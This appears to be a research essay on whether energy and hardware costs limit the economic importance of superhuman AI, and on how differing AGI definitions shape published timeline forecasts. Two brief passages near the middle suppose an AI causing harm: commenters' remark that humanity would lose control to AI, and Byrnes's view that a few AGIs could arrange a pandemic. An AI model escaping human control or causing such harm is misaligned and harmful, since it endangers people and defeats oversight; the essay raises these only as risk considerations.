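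Cannell's wiring figure has held up worst. At 1 eV, it comes to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. An ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre. That is at least 30 times less, and still several times less than his lower figure of 0.1 eV. Cannell's number does match the short wires inside today's chips, so it seems to describe current engineering rather than a law of nature. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reaches a similar conclusion, calling the wiring model "likely invalid". The contest's organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but judged the entries as a layman.

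The two positions imply very different limits on progress beyond human parity. Cannell estimated that existing chips could run a brain-sized model on about 1,000 watts, compared with the brain's 10, if anyone knew how to build one. On his view, conventional hardware could close that hundredfold gap but improve little further. If Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude are achievable, hardware could become a million times more efficient than the brain. At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, that would add 300 points without using more energy, though it is unclear what IQ points mean so far above the human range.

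Even if Cannell is right, the limit he describes is on efficiency, and a system can still do more by using more energy. The brain uses so little energy partly because our ancestors had to find food for it, and its size is limited by childbirth. A data centre has neither constraint. Efficient hardware also doesn't imply efficient software, since people whose brains use about the same power differ enormously in what they can do.

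## Whether energy limits the economic importance of superhuman AI

A data centre can use far more power than a brain, but somebody has to generate the electricity and the owner has to pay for it. Energy could therefore limit the economic importance of superhuman AI through its price or quantity. If electricity costs too much, a system that outperforms every worker will still be more expensive than the workers. If there is too little of it, only a few systems could run at once, even if each were cheap to run.

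### Cannell's argument and the replies

In *Brain Efficiency*, the essay that set out his view of the brain's physical limits, Jacob Cannell argued that energy efficiency matters a great deal for forecasts of AGI. His economic case is mostly in the comments below the essay, in an exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It comes down to four steps:

1. AI is economically important only if it outcompetes people.
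2. It outcompetes people only if it does their work at a lower cost.
3. Energy is part of that cost.
4. So there is a limit to how much more energy than a person AI can use and still be economically important.

Cannell put the limit at about 10,000 times, because people cost far more than the energy they run on. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he said that workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than their energy, though elsewhere he said three. The ratio depends on whether one counts the energy used by the brain or by the whole body. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, powering a 20-watt brain would cost $0.002 an hour, so a $20 hourly wage is 10,000 times the brain's energy cost. The same wage is only 2,000 times the cost of powering the whole body at 100 watts.

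Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build, because evolution often produces efficient designs even where simple, wasteful ones would work almost as well. In the comments he told Cannell that "Energy efficiency is not relevant to predicting the future of AGI". He asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. He took AGI to mean software that does all important intellectual tasks as well as the brain does, "cost be damned". He also believed that energy was less than a tenth of the cost of compute, so chip designers could use more of it to get faster chips or cheaper manufacturing.

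Kokotajlo is right about the definition, but this doesn't answer Cannell's argument, because a company deciding whether to replace its staff has to consider cost even if the definition of AGI leaves it out. Kokotajlo's point about energy's share of the cost is more relevant, because it suggests that the cost of electricity would hardly affect the company's decision.

The two agreed that a billionfold disadvantage in energy would be a serious obstacle and that a hundredfold or thousandfold one would not. Cannell accepted that energy would not be an especially tight constraint on the first human-level systems, but he maintained that it would be for superintelligence, because a system able to overpower humanity would need computation on a scale comparable to humanity's.

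Another commenter, Vaniver, questioned the choice of energy as the measure. Birds fly more miles per calorie than planes do, but a plane can still be cheaper if jet fuel is much easier to obtain than bird food. The plane is also far better if the measure is travel time from New York to London. Brains might likewise be very efficient per joule but very inefficient per dollar or per hour.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a server with 1,000 times the brain's power consumption and comparable performance would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, then $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. He had first written 10,000 times, using 12 watts for the brain. He changed the multiple to 1,000 after a reader pointed out that 10,000 brains at 20 watts each draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour even at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour.

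### The break-even point

A system that works at human speed and uses m times the power of a 20-watt brain costs $0.002 × m an hour in electricity, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That is $2 an hour at 1,000 times the brain's power, $20 at 10,000 times and $2 million at a billion times. So Byrnes's corrected figure is right, and so is Cannell's limit of roughly 10,000, if electricity is the only cost.

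Hardware usually costs much more than energy. Cannell estimated that a thousand copies of a brain-sized model could run together on about a thousand graphics processors, using 1 kilowatt per copy. He put the full rental price per copy at $5,000 a year on the cheapest market or $20,000 for business-grade chips. His estimate for power and cooling was about $2,000, or 40% of the lower price and 10% of the higher one. But using a kilowatt all year costs only $876 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, which would lower those shares to about 18% and 4%.

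More recent prices also support Kokotajlo's figure. In 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. Spread over five years, $50 billion is $10 billion a year. Electricity to run the centre at full power costs $876 million a year at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, which is about 8% of the combined cost of construction and electricity. At $0.15 the share would be 12%. Including interest and staff costs would lower the share.

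The last column below assumes that electricity is 8% of the total and that a system needing more power needs proportionally more hardware:

| Power compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Electricity and hardware per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kW | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $25 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $250 |
| 1 billion times | 20 GW | $2 million | $25 million |

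Byrnes's system costs $25 an hour, including $2 for electricity, so it would not undercut a minimum-wage worker but would easily undercut a software engineer who costs $120. With hardware included, a system breaks even with a $15 worker at 600 times the brain's power, with a $40 worker at 1,600 times and with the engineer at 4,800 times. The limit therefore comes mainly from the number of chips a system needs, and electricity is a small part of it.

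Running a system faster raises its electricity cost per hour, but not the cost of a given piece of work. Suppose a system draws 10,000 times the brain's power and thinks 1,000 times faster. Its electricity costs $20 an hour, but it does 1,000 hours of human thinking in that time, so each hour of human thinking costs two cents. If the system instead needs 10,000 times the brain's energy for each thought and is also 1,000 times faster, it draws 200 megawatts. Its electricity then costs $20,000 an hour, or $20 for each hour of human thinking.

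A machine that can do every job may have to hold far more knowledge than any single brain. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) accounts for this by comparing the machine's cost for a task with the cost of the human labour it replaces. The cost of maintaining the whole system is then spread across all the tasks it does, just as the cost of one person's work doesn't include supporting all of humanity.

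### How many systems a power supply can run

An hourly price shows whether one more system would be worth running. It doesn't show whether there is enough electricity for a hundred million of them. One gigawatt can run a million systems at 1 kilowatt each, or 50,000 at 20 kilowatts. A machine can also work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so each system that works at human speed could cover about 4.4 full-time jobs:

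| Power supply | Jobs covered at 1 kW per system | Jobs covered at 20 kW per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 4.4 million | 219,000 |
| 30 GW | 131 million | 6.6 million |
| 5 TW | 22 billion | 1.1 billion |

Cannell used a similar calculation to argue that energy would limit the number of AIs. He noted that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, which could run only 250 million systems at 20 kilowatts each. Actual generation averages about 3.5 terawatts, which would run 175 million systems and leave no power for anything else.

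Cannell's essay is more optimistic because it assumes 1 kilowatt per agent. He wrote that the world could support billions of such agents without dramatically increasing power production. That seems too optimistic even at 1 kilowatt each, since every billion agents would need a terawatt, more than a quarter of current power production. He expected that if brain-like chips eventually cut the requirement to 10 watts, near-future power supplies could run up to a trillion agents and the economy would grow at least a hundredfold.

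An AI working at human speed could plausibly use about 1 kilowatt for the kind of work that agents already do. Luo and colleagues measured a server that used 830 watt-hours per software task. If a person would need an hour for the same task, an AI working at that speed would use 0.83 kilowatts. More capable systems could need much more power, particularly if they gain their ability by reasoning for longer.

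In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is 1.5% of global electricity and an average of 47 gigawatts. AI accounted for perhaps a quarter of that. AI's share has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2025, although capacity is higher than average use. The IEA expected data centres of all kinds to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Epoch AI has projected that the United States alone will have more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity by then.

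There is enough electricity for a very large AI workforce only if each system needs about a kilowatt or less. At 20 kilowatts per system, the 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 would cover fewer than seven million jobs, while the world has more than three billion workers.

### Chips or electricity first?

Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity, because making more chips is much harder than making enough solar panels to power them. Cannell agreed that chips were by far the tighter limit at the time, when Nvidia made only a few hundred thousand high-end processors a year. If each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 300,000 of them would draw 0.45 gigawatts. AI capacity has since grown by tens of gigawatts, so chip production has expanded greatly.

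Electricity has become the first limit on AI in some places. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. The shortage was local rather than global, since 30 gigawatts is less than 1% of the world's generation. A data centre needs its power at one site, and new power lines and plants can take years to build. Data centres are forecast to account for between about a quarter and three-quarters of the growth in American electricity use this decade, and the IEA's forecast is 62%.

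A shortage of electricity would probably slow AI's growth more than it would make AI unprofitable. If electricity is 8% of the cost of compute, doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of compute by only 8%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users, whose bills would rise.

A shortage of chips or power also makes the cost of running a system a poor guide to what people will pay for it. Cannell predicted that if AGI existed today, chip prices would rise sharply until they absorbed most of AGI's cost advantage, and would stay high until chip factories caught up with demand. In the economic model of automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), compute may likewise earn very high returns at first, then the same return as any other capital once there is enough of it, though the adjustment could take a long time.

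### Comparative advantage

While compute is scarce, people can keep jobs that machines do better. Suppose an hour of a system's time can produce drug research worth $500 or process four insurance claims worth $20 each. A clerk can process two claims an hour and cannot do the research. The system is twice as fast at claims, but each hour it spent on them would gain $80 and lose $500, so the clerk keeps the job and can earn up to $40 an hour. Each party does the work in which it gives up the least, which economists call comparative advantage.

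Comparative advantage protects the clerk's job better than the clerk's wage. If the insurer can rent another hour of the system for $10, it can keep doing the research and use the extra hour to process four claims at $2.50 each. The clerk would then have to work for $5 an hour to compete. How long people benefit from comparative advantage therefore depends on how fast companies can add compute, and on how much energy and hardware each system needs.

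### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages as compute grows without limit. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that machines use on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo defines AGI as the point when α is finite for every kind of work. The definition has no limit on cost, so AGI might be able to do a job that nobody would find worth automating.

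He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy, advancing science and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. His main result is that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

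This is consistent with comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, never required both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices, and here the machines are like the large country. Suppose that people did all the nursing and machines did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would have more of everything except nursing. An extra hour of nursing would become so valuable that it would be worth moving some compute into it.

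Once machines do some of all the bottleneck work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + Σ α × L),

where Q is now the economy's total compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. The sum covers all workers, each doing the job in which they save the most compute. A worker's hourly wage is A × α. For example, if a unit of compute adds $2 of output and it takes 20 units to replace an hour of nursing, a nurse earns $40 an hour.

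The nurse's wage stops growing, but the economy doesn't. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a bundle of computation and energy where machines do physical work, so the quantities can be in units of power. If all the world's workers together save 1 terawatt of machine power, then labour's share of income is:

| Machine power | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|
| 1 TW | 50% |
| 9 TW | 10% |
| 99 TW | 1% |

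More efficient AI does not necessarily lower wages in this model. If AI became ten times more efficient at everything, each worker would save a tenth as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, so the nurse would still earn $40. Wages for a job fall if AI improves faster at that job than at others.

Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. One reason is that people could always trade only with each other and produce what they did before, so as a group they don't have to accept less. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes from the paper, he suggests that compute might go to problems such as asteroid defence and fusion energy, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged".

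### Objections to the model

The claim about wages depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, object that rare minerals, space and energy could also limit growth. They say his results would hold only if AI replaced the use of those resources as well as labour. This is a serious problem for the claim that workers gain, because people could not go back to their old economy if data centre operators had outbid them for the land and electricity it ran on. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* finds that fixed resources of this kind can eventually cause stagnation and a collapse in wages.

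Wages could also fall if companies can keep building machines cheaply. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models output as Y = A × F(K, L + M), where K is ordinary capital, L is labour and M is the stock of AI and robots. Since M adds directly to L, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same work. The paper predicts that wages will decline as machines accumulate, and proposes giving workers a small part of the much larger output.

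If hardware becomes very cheap, electricity will make up most of a machine's cost. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a system that needs 20 kilowatts could not push the wage for its work below $2 an hour, while one that needs 1 kilowatt could push it down to 10 cents. Greater energy efficiency could therefore matter much more to workers in the long run than it does to buyers of AI today.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors' annual performance gain fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics processors have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect on language models as 22,000 times more compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. This is about 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.5-fold for hardware, the rates Genewein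 and colleagues use.

One of their examples is out of date. In October 2025 they cited ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which the best AI scored 16% and humans averaged 62%, as a domain where matching people might take many orders of magnitude more compute. About a year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. A low score on a new test is weak evidence that a task will keep requiring large amounts of compute.

Their warning about cost is harder to dismiss. They cite Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied tasks that computer vision could already do and estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for 20 years reduces it about a millionfold, so at least some of this work must be extremely expensive to automate. Electricity is unlikely to be the main reason. A more plausible reason is the cost of building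 a system for one small workplace, where that cost is spread over few tasks. General-purpose AI may reduce that cost faster than Svanberg and colleagues assumed.

### When a few systems are enough

Cannell's first step, that AI must outcompete people to be economically important, is false for results that people cannot produce. Suppose no team of people could find a drug worth $10 billion. A system drawing a billion times the brain's power would cost $25 million an hour, including hardware, or $4.2 billion for a week. If it found the drug within that week, the run would be worth the cost. It would need 20 gigawatts, two-thirds of the AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025, but only for that week.

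Training such a system is a much bigger obstacle, and Cannell's example of a billionfold disadvantage was about training. If the system had to learn for the 25 years a person takes to grow up, running at 20 gigawatts, it would use 4,380 terawatt-hours and cost $438 billion in electricity alone. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the same training would cost about $4.4 million in electricity.

Energy use is also a poor measure of what a group of minds can do. One commenter observed that SpaceX's employees use about as many calories as the same number of high-school students, but the students can't build rockets. Another had suggested that electricity would limit AI to roughly a billion brain-equivalents until it could expand the world's power supply. Someone replied that humanity would have lost control long before AI reached that number.

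The amount of power a dangerous system would need is very uncertain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as von Neumann at human speed, after a few years of work on the algorithms. Cannell thought the smallest practical installation was about a thousand processors, drawing a megawatt.

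Most of this gap comes from different estimates of how much memory is needed. Cannell counted about 10¹⁵ bits of information in the brain's synapses, too much for a single processor to hold. Byrnes argued that what a brain has learned would fit in about 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. Nobody has built a system that shows which estimate is right, but even at Cannell's estimate of a megawatt, the electricity would cost only $100 an hour.

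Byrnes argues that the danger depends on what a system can do in absolute terms. He thinks one or a few AGIs able to do innovative science could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if other people had much larger systems. An energy limit on the number of AIs would offer little protection against that. High energy use could still help governments notice a project, since a supercomputer is hard to hide from a power company, but a project running on a gaming computer would go unnoticed.

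### Robots and mass replacement

Energy is a much tighter limit on a robot that carries its own computer. Suppose its battery holds 2 kilowatt-hours. Ignoring the energy needed for movement, a 1-kilowatt computer would drain it in two hours and a 20-kilowatt computer in six minutes. A computer as efficient as a brain could run for 100 hours. Cannell thinks this limit is partly why robotics has lagged behind other AI. A robot can avoid the problem by using a radio link to a data centre, as Byrnes suggests, but then it needs a fast and reliable connection wherever it works.

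At $20,000 a year per agent, Cannell expected AI to have perhaps a tenfold cost advantage over programmers and researchers, but little or none over low-paid manual labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference between cognitive and physical work to Restrepo's equations. The paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics. If physical bottleneck work needs enough compute relative to the supply, people can keep doing it for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income while the economy grows. People keep this work forever only if compute stops growing or if no amount of compute is enough to automate it.

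Energy could also delay the large-scale replacement of office workers. Covering a billion full-time jobs would take about 228 million systems running around the clock. At 20 kilowatts each, they would need 4.6 terawatts, more than all the electricity the world now generates. At 1 kilowatt each, they would need 228 gigawatts, about twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. A forecast that AI will do a billion people's jobs by that year therefore requires building power plants much faster than the IEA expects, or systems that do a person's work on less than half a kilowatt.

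## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Published forecasts for when AI will surpass people range from 2027 to the next century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and the rest comes from forecasting questions that define such AI differently. One definition requires AI to do a surgeon's job for less than a surgeon's pay, while another requires it only to pass four tests, regardless of cost.

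### What the questions ask

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked some AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups of researchers had to judge feasibility, not adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey that set a lower standard. Machines had to beat the median person paid to do a task in 2019, on more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations.

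The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and inference may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

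The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of milestones. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper". The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

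In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) instead asked users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, about a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, "at least some humans" must be able to complete each test. In the first, judges try to tell the system from a person during a two-hour conversation. The others are assembling a complicated model car, answering exam questions in many subjects and solving programming problems.

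| Question | Reference population | Breadth | Cost condition | Energy condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | human workers | every task | cheaper than workers | none |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | human workers | every occupation | cheaper than workers | none |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | median person paid for the task in 2019 | over 90% of O*NET tasks | none | none |
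| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | at most 5 times human labour | none |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | best engineer at a leading AI company | all coding tasks | much cheaper, and much faster | none |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | top human experts | virtually all cognitive tasks | none stated | none |
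| Barnett, general AI | at least some humans | four tests | none | none |

None of these definitions mentions energy. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes an energy shortage as one of several shortages that could slow the growth of compute. In that model, a lack of energy can delay a milestone, but energy is not a criterion for whether a system has reached it.

A cost condition limits energy use indirectly. For a worker who costs $40 an hour, the Forecasting Research Institute's limit is $200 an hour. If electricity is 8% of the cost of compute, as in the data-centre estimate above, electricity could account for $16 of that. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, $16 buys 160 kilowatt-hours, so a system working at human speed could draw 160 kilowatts, or 8,000 times the power of a brain. Requiring the system to be "cheaper than workers" would limit it to 32 kilowatts. Both power limits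 would rise if hardware became cheaper, because more of the budget could go on electricity.

Under the institute's limit, a system can also count as AGI while costing five times as much as the people it outperforms. Employers would usually have no reason to buy it. If inference prices fell by a factor of four a year, its cost would match that of human labour about 14 months later.

### Every task or every occupation

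The AI Impacts survey is the best evidence that wording matters, because it assigned questions to respondents at random. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers for a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

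| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The even-odds year for all occupations is 69 years later than the one for all tasks. This order seems wrong, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. A similar gap appeared in 2016, when the even-odds year for all tasks was 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers then put full automation of labour 122 years away, in 2138.

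The averages could have created some of this gap, so it helps to look at what people wrote down. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

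Adamczewski found that respondents were split on occupations. For the year 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The forecast of 2116 is therefore a compromise between the two groups, and few people in either would give it as their own.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this difference can't explain much of the gap. If disruption alone lowered the 20-year probability from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think science had less than a 7% chance (0.02/0.30) of avoiding major disruption over the next 20 years.

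Another possibility is that people included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. However, when the survey asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77. Neither is mainly manual work, though AI researchers may have been thinking of their own jobs.

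The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an especially difficult job, before giving a date for all occupations. After picturing a surgeon at work, a respondent may see "every occupation" as a much harder goal than "every task" seems to someone who has read only those words. Respondents may also have inadvertently predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

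The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Adamczewski thinks the task and occupation answers should be combined, because people who see two headline figures will choose the one they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cite the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A combined forecast prevents selective quotation, but it also averages two answers that contradict each other for reasons nobody has explained. It seems better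 to quote both dates with the wording of each question.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, under the definition in the table, would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

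People who quote 2050 often leave out the assumption. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The superforecasters' date matches the AI Impacts survey's 2047, but their milestone is easier in most respects. The survey required machines to do every task more cheaply than people, while the superforecasters' definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a system to fail a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as people.

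*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026. The forecasters put a 35–65% chance on TED-AI arriving before 2028, and now describe it as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

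In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for Barnett's general AI was October 2033, with about 1,800 people contributing. The estimate for "weakly general" AI was August 2027, about six years earlier. The tests for weakly general AI, as quoted by Our World in Data (2023), are ones that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A saved copy at Longterm Wiki shows that the estimate for Barnett's general AI was September 2032 in March 2026.

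### Separating definitions from everything else

A gap between two of these forecasts could come from the definition, the forecasters, the date or the evidence they had. The cleanest comparisons are those in which only one of these changed, or nearly so:

| What changed | What stayed about the same | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks to occupations, 2023 | survey and date, with random groups | 69 years later |
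| Naming years to giving probabilities, 2023 | survey, date and definition | 17 years later |
| Weakly general to general AI, October 2025 | website and date | 6 years later |
| Experts to superforecasters, spring 2026 | definition and date | 3 years earlier |
| New forecasting model, December 2025 | forecasting group | 3 to 5 years later |

The last row refers to forecasts of when AI would fully automate coding. The AI Futures Project attributes most of that delay to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence.

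The group's forecasts then moved the other way when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The largest shift came in November. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

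New evidence caused most of the November shift. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). Under their most aggressive model, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3, which the same calculation converts to an AI multiplier of 1.2 to 2.4. That range is wide for the main evidence behind such a precise date, although several simpler extrapolations also pointed to late 2027 or the first half of 2028.

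Differences in definition explain little of the two-decade gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so it should arrive later if only capability matters. The panel's definition is stricter in another way, because it requires a commercial product at a limited cost. That could delay the panel's date if a company kept its best system to itself for a while or if the system was too expensive at first. But even a system that cost 100 times too much would come within the limit in a little over three years if prices fell fourfold each year.

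The polling dates don't explain the rest of the gap either. The panel answered six months before the METR report that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast, but Kokotajlo already expected automated coding by mid-2028 at the time. Most of the gap probably comes from forecasters disagreeing, particularly over how much AI will speed up its own development.

Recent results favour the people who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the poll closed.

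The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys made worse forecasts about mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

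Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that most expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. A good record on test scores therefore supports an early date for TED-AI more than one for the automation of every occupation.

### One system, six answers

A hypothetical system performs at the 99th percentile of working professionals on nearly every task, including physical tasks, which it does by controlling a robot. It is below the median at interpreting architectural drawings and at remembering clients from one month to the next. It works at human speed and costs $500 an hour to run.

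| Question | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, or every occupation | No | It is worse than many people at two tasks and dearer than nearly all workers |
| Over 90% of O*NET tasks | Yes | Two weak tasks fit within the 10% allowance, and cost doesn't count |
| 90th-percentile professional | No | It costs more than five times as much as anyone paid under $100 an hour |
| Superhuman coder | No | The best engineers are better, and they are cheaper |
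| TED-AI | Probably not | One professional in 100 is better at each task, and those are the top experts |
| Metaculus general AI | Yes, if it passes the four tests | Neither weak task is on the list, and cost doesn't count |

The Forecasting Research Institute's question would still resolve "no" if the system were free. Suppose an architect's job consists of 15 tasks, including both of the tasks the system does poorly. The system then passes 13 of 15, or 87%, which is below the required 90%. If an accountant's job has 30 tasks, including the same two, the system passes 28 of them, or 93%, and meets the threshold. But the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the shortfall in architecture alone would delay the milestone.

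The system's hourly price also can't be compared with a person's pay without knowing how fast the system works. If it worked 12.5 times as fast as a person, an hour's worth of human work would cost $40, and the cost objection would no longer apply to most professional jobs. If prices fell by a factor of four a year, they would have the same effect in about 22 months. Lowering the price would still not make the system a TED-AI.

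The two weak tasks matter less when a definition refers to "machines" in the plural. *Forecasting AI Progress* allows machines to qualify "collectively", so a separate program could interpret the drawings. Barnett's question requires one unified system, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify.

### Who decides

No one will ever score the AI Impacts forecasts for all tasks or all occupations the way a betting market settles a bet. The survey has no judge to decide whether a milestone has been reached, and because it defines milestones by "feasibility, not adoption", one could be reached without anyone building the machines.

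The Forecasting Research Institute uses its own panel as the judge, so members forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need to test a human sample, which would be difficult. The smallest sample that can establish the 90th percentile is 29 people per occupation, so 300 occupations would need 8,700 professionals. Each would have to be tested on every task in their job and perform as they did in 2025, before they had better AI tools.

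A panel's opinion is easier to get, but it can be wrong, and the panel's membership can change. Panelists might also interpret the standard differently. A footnote to the institute's own results describes AGI as exceeding "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a considerably higher standard than the 90th percentile.

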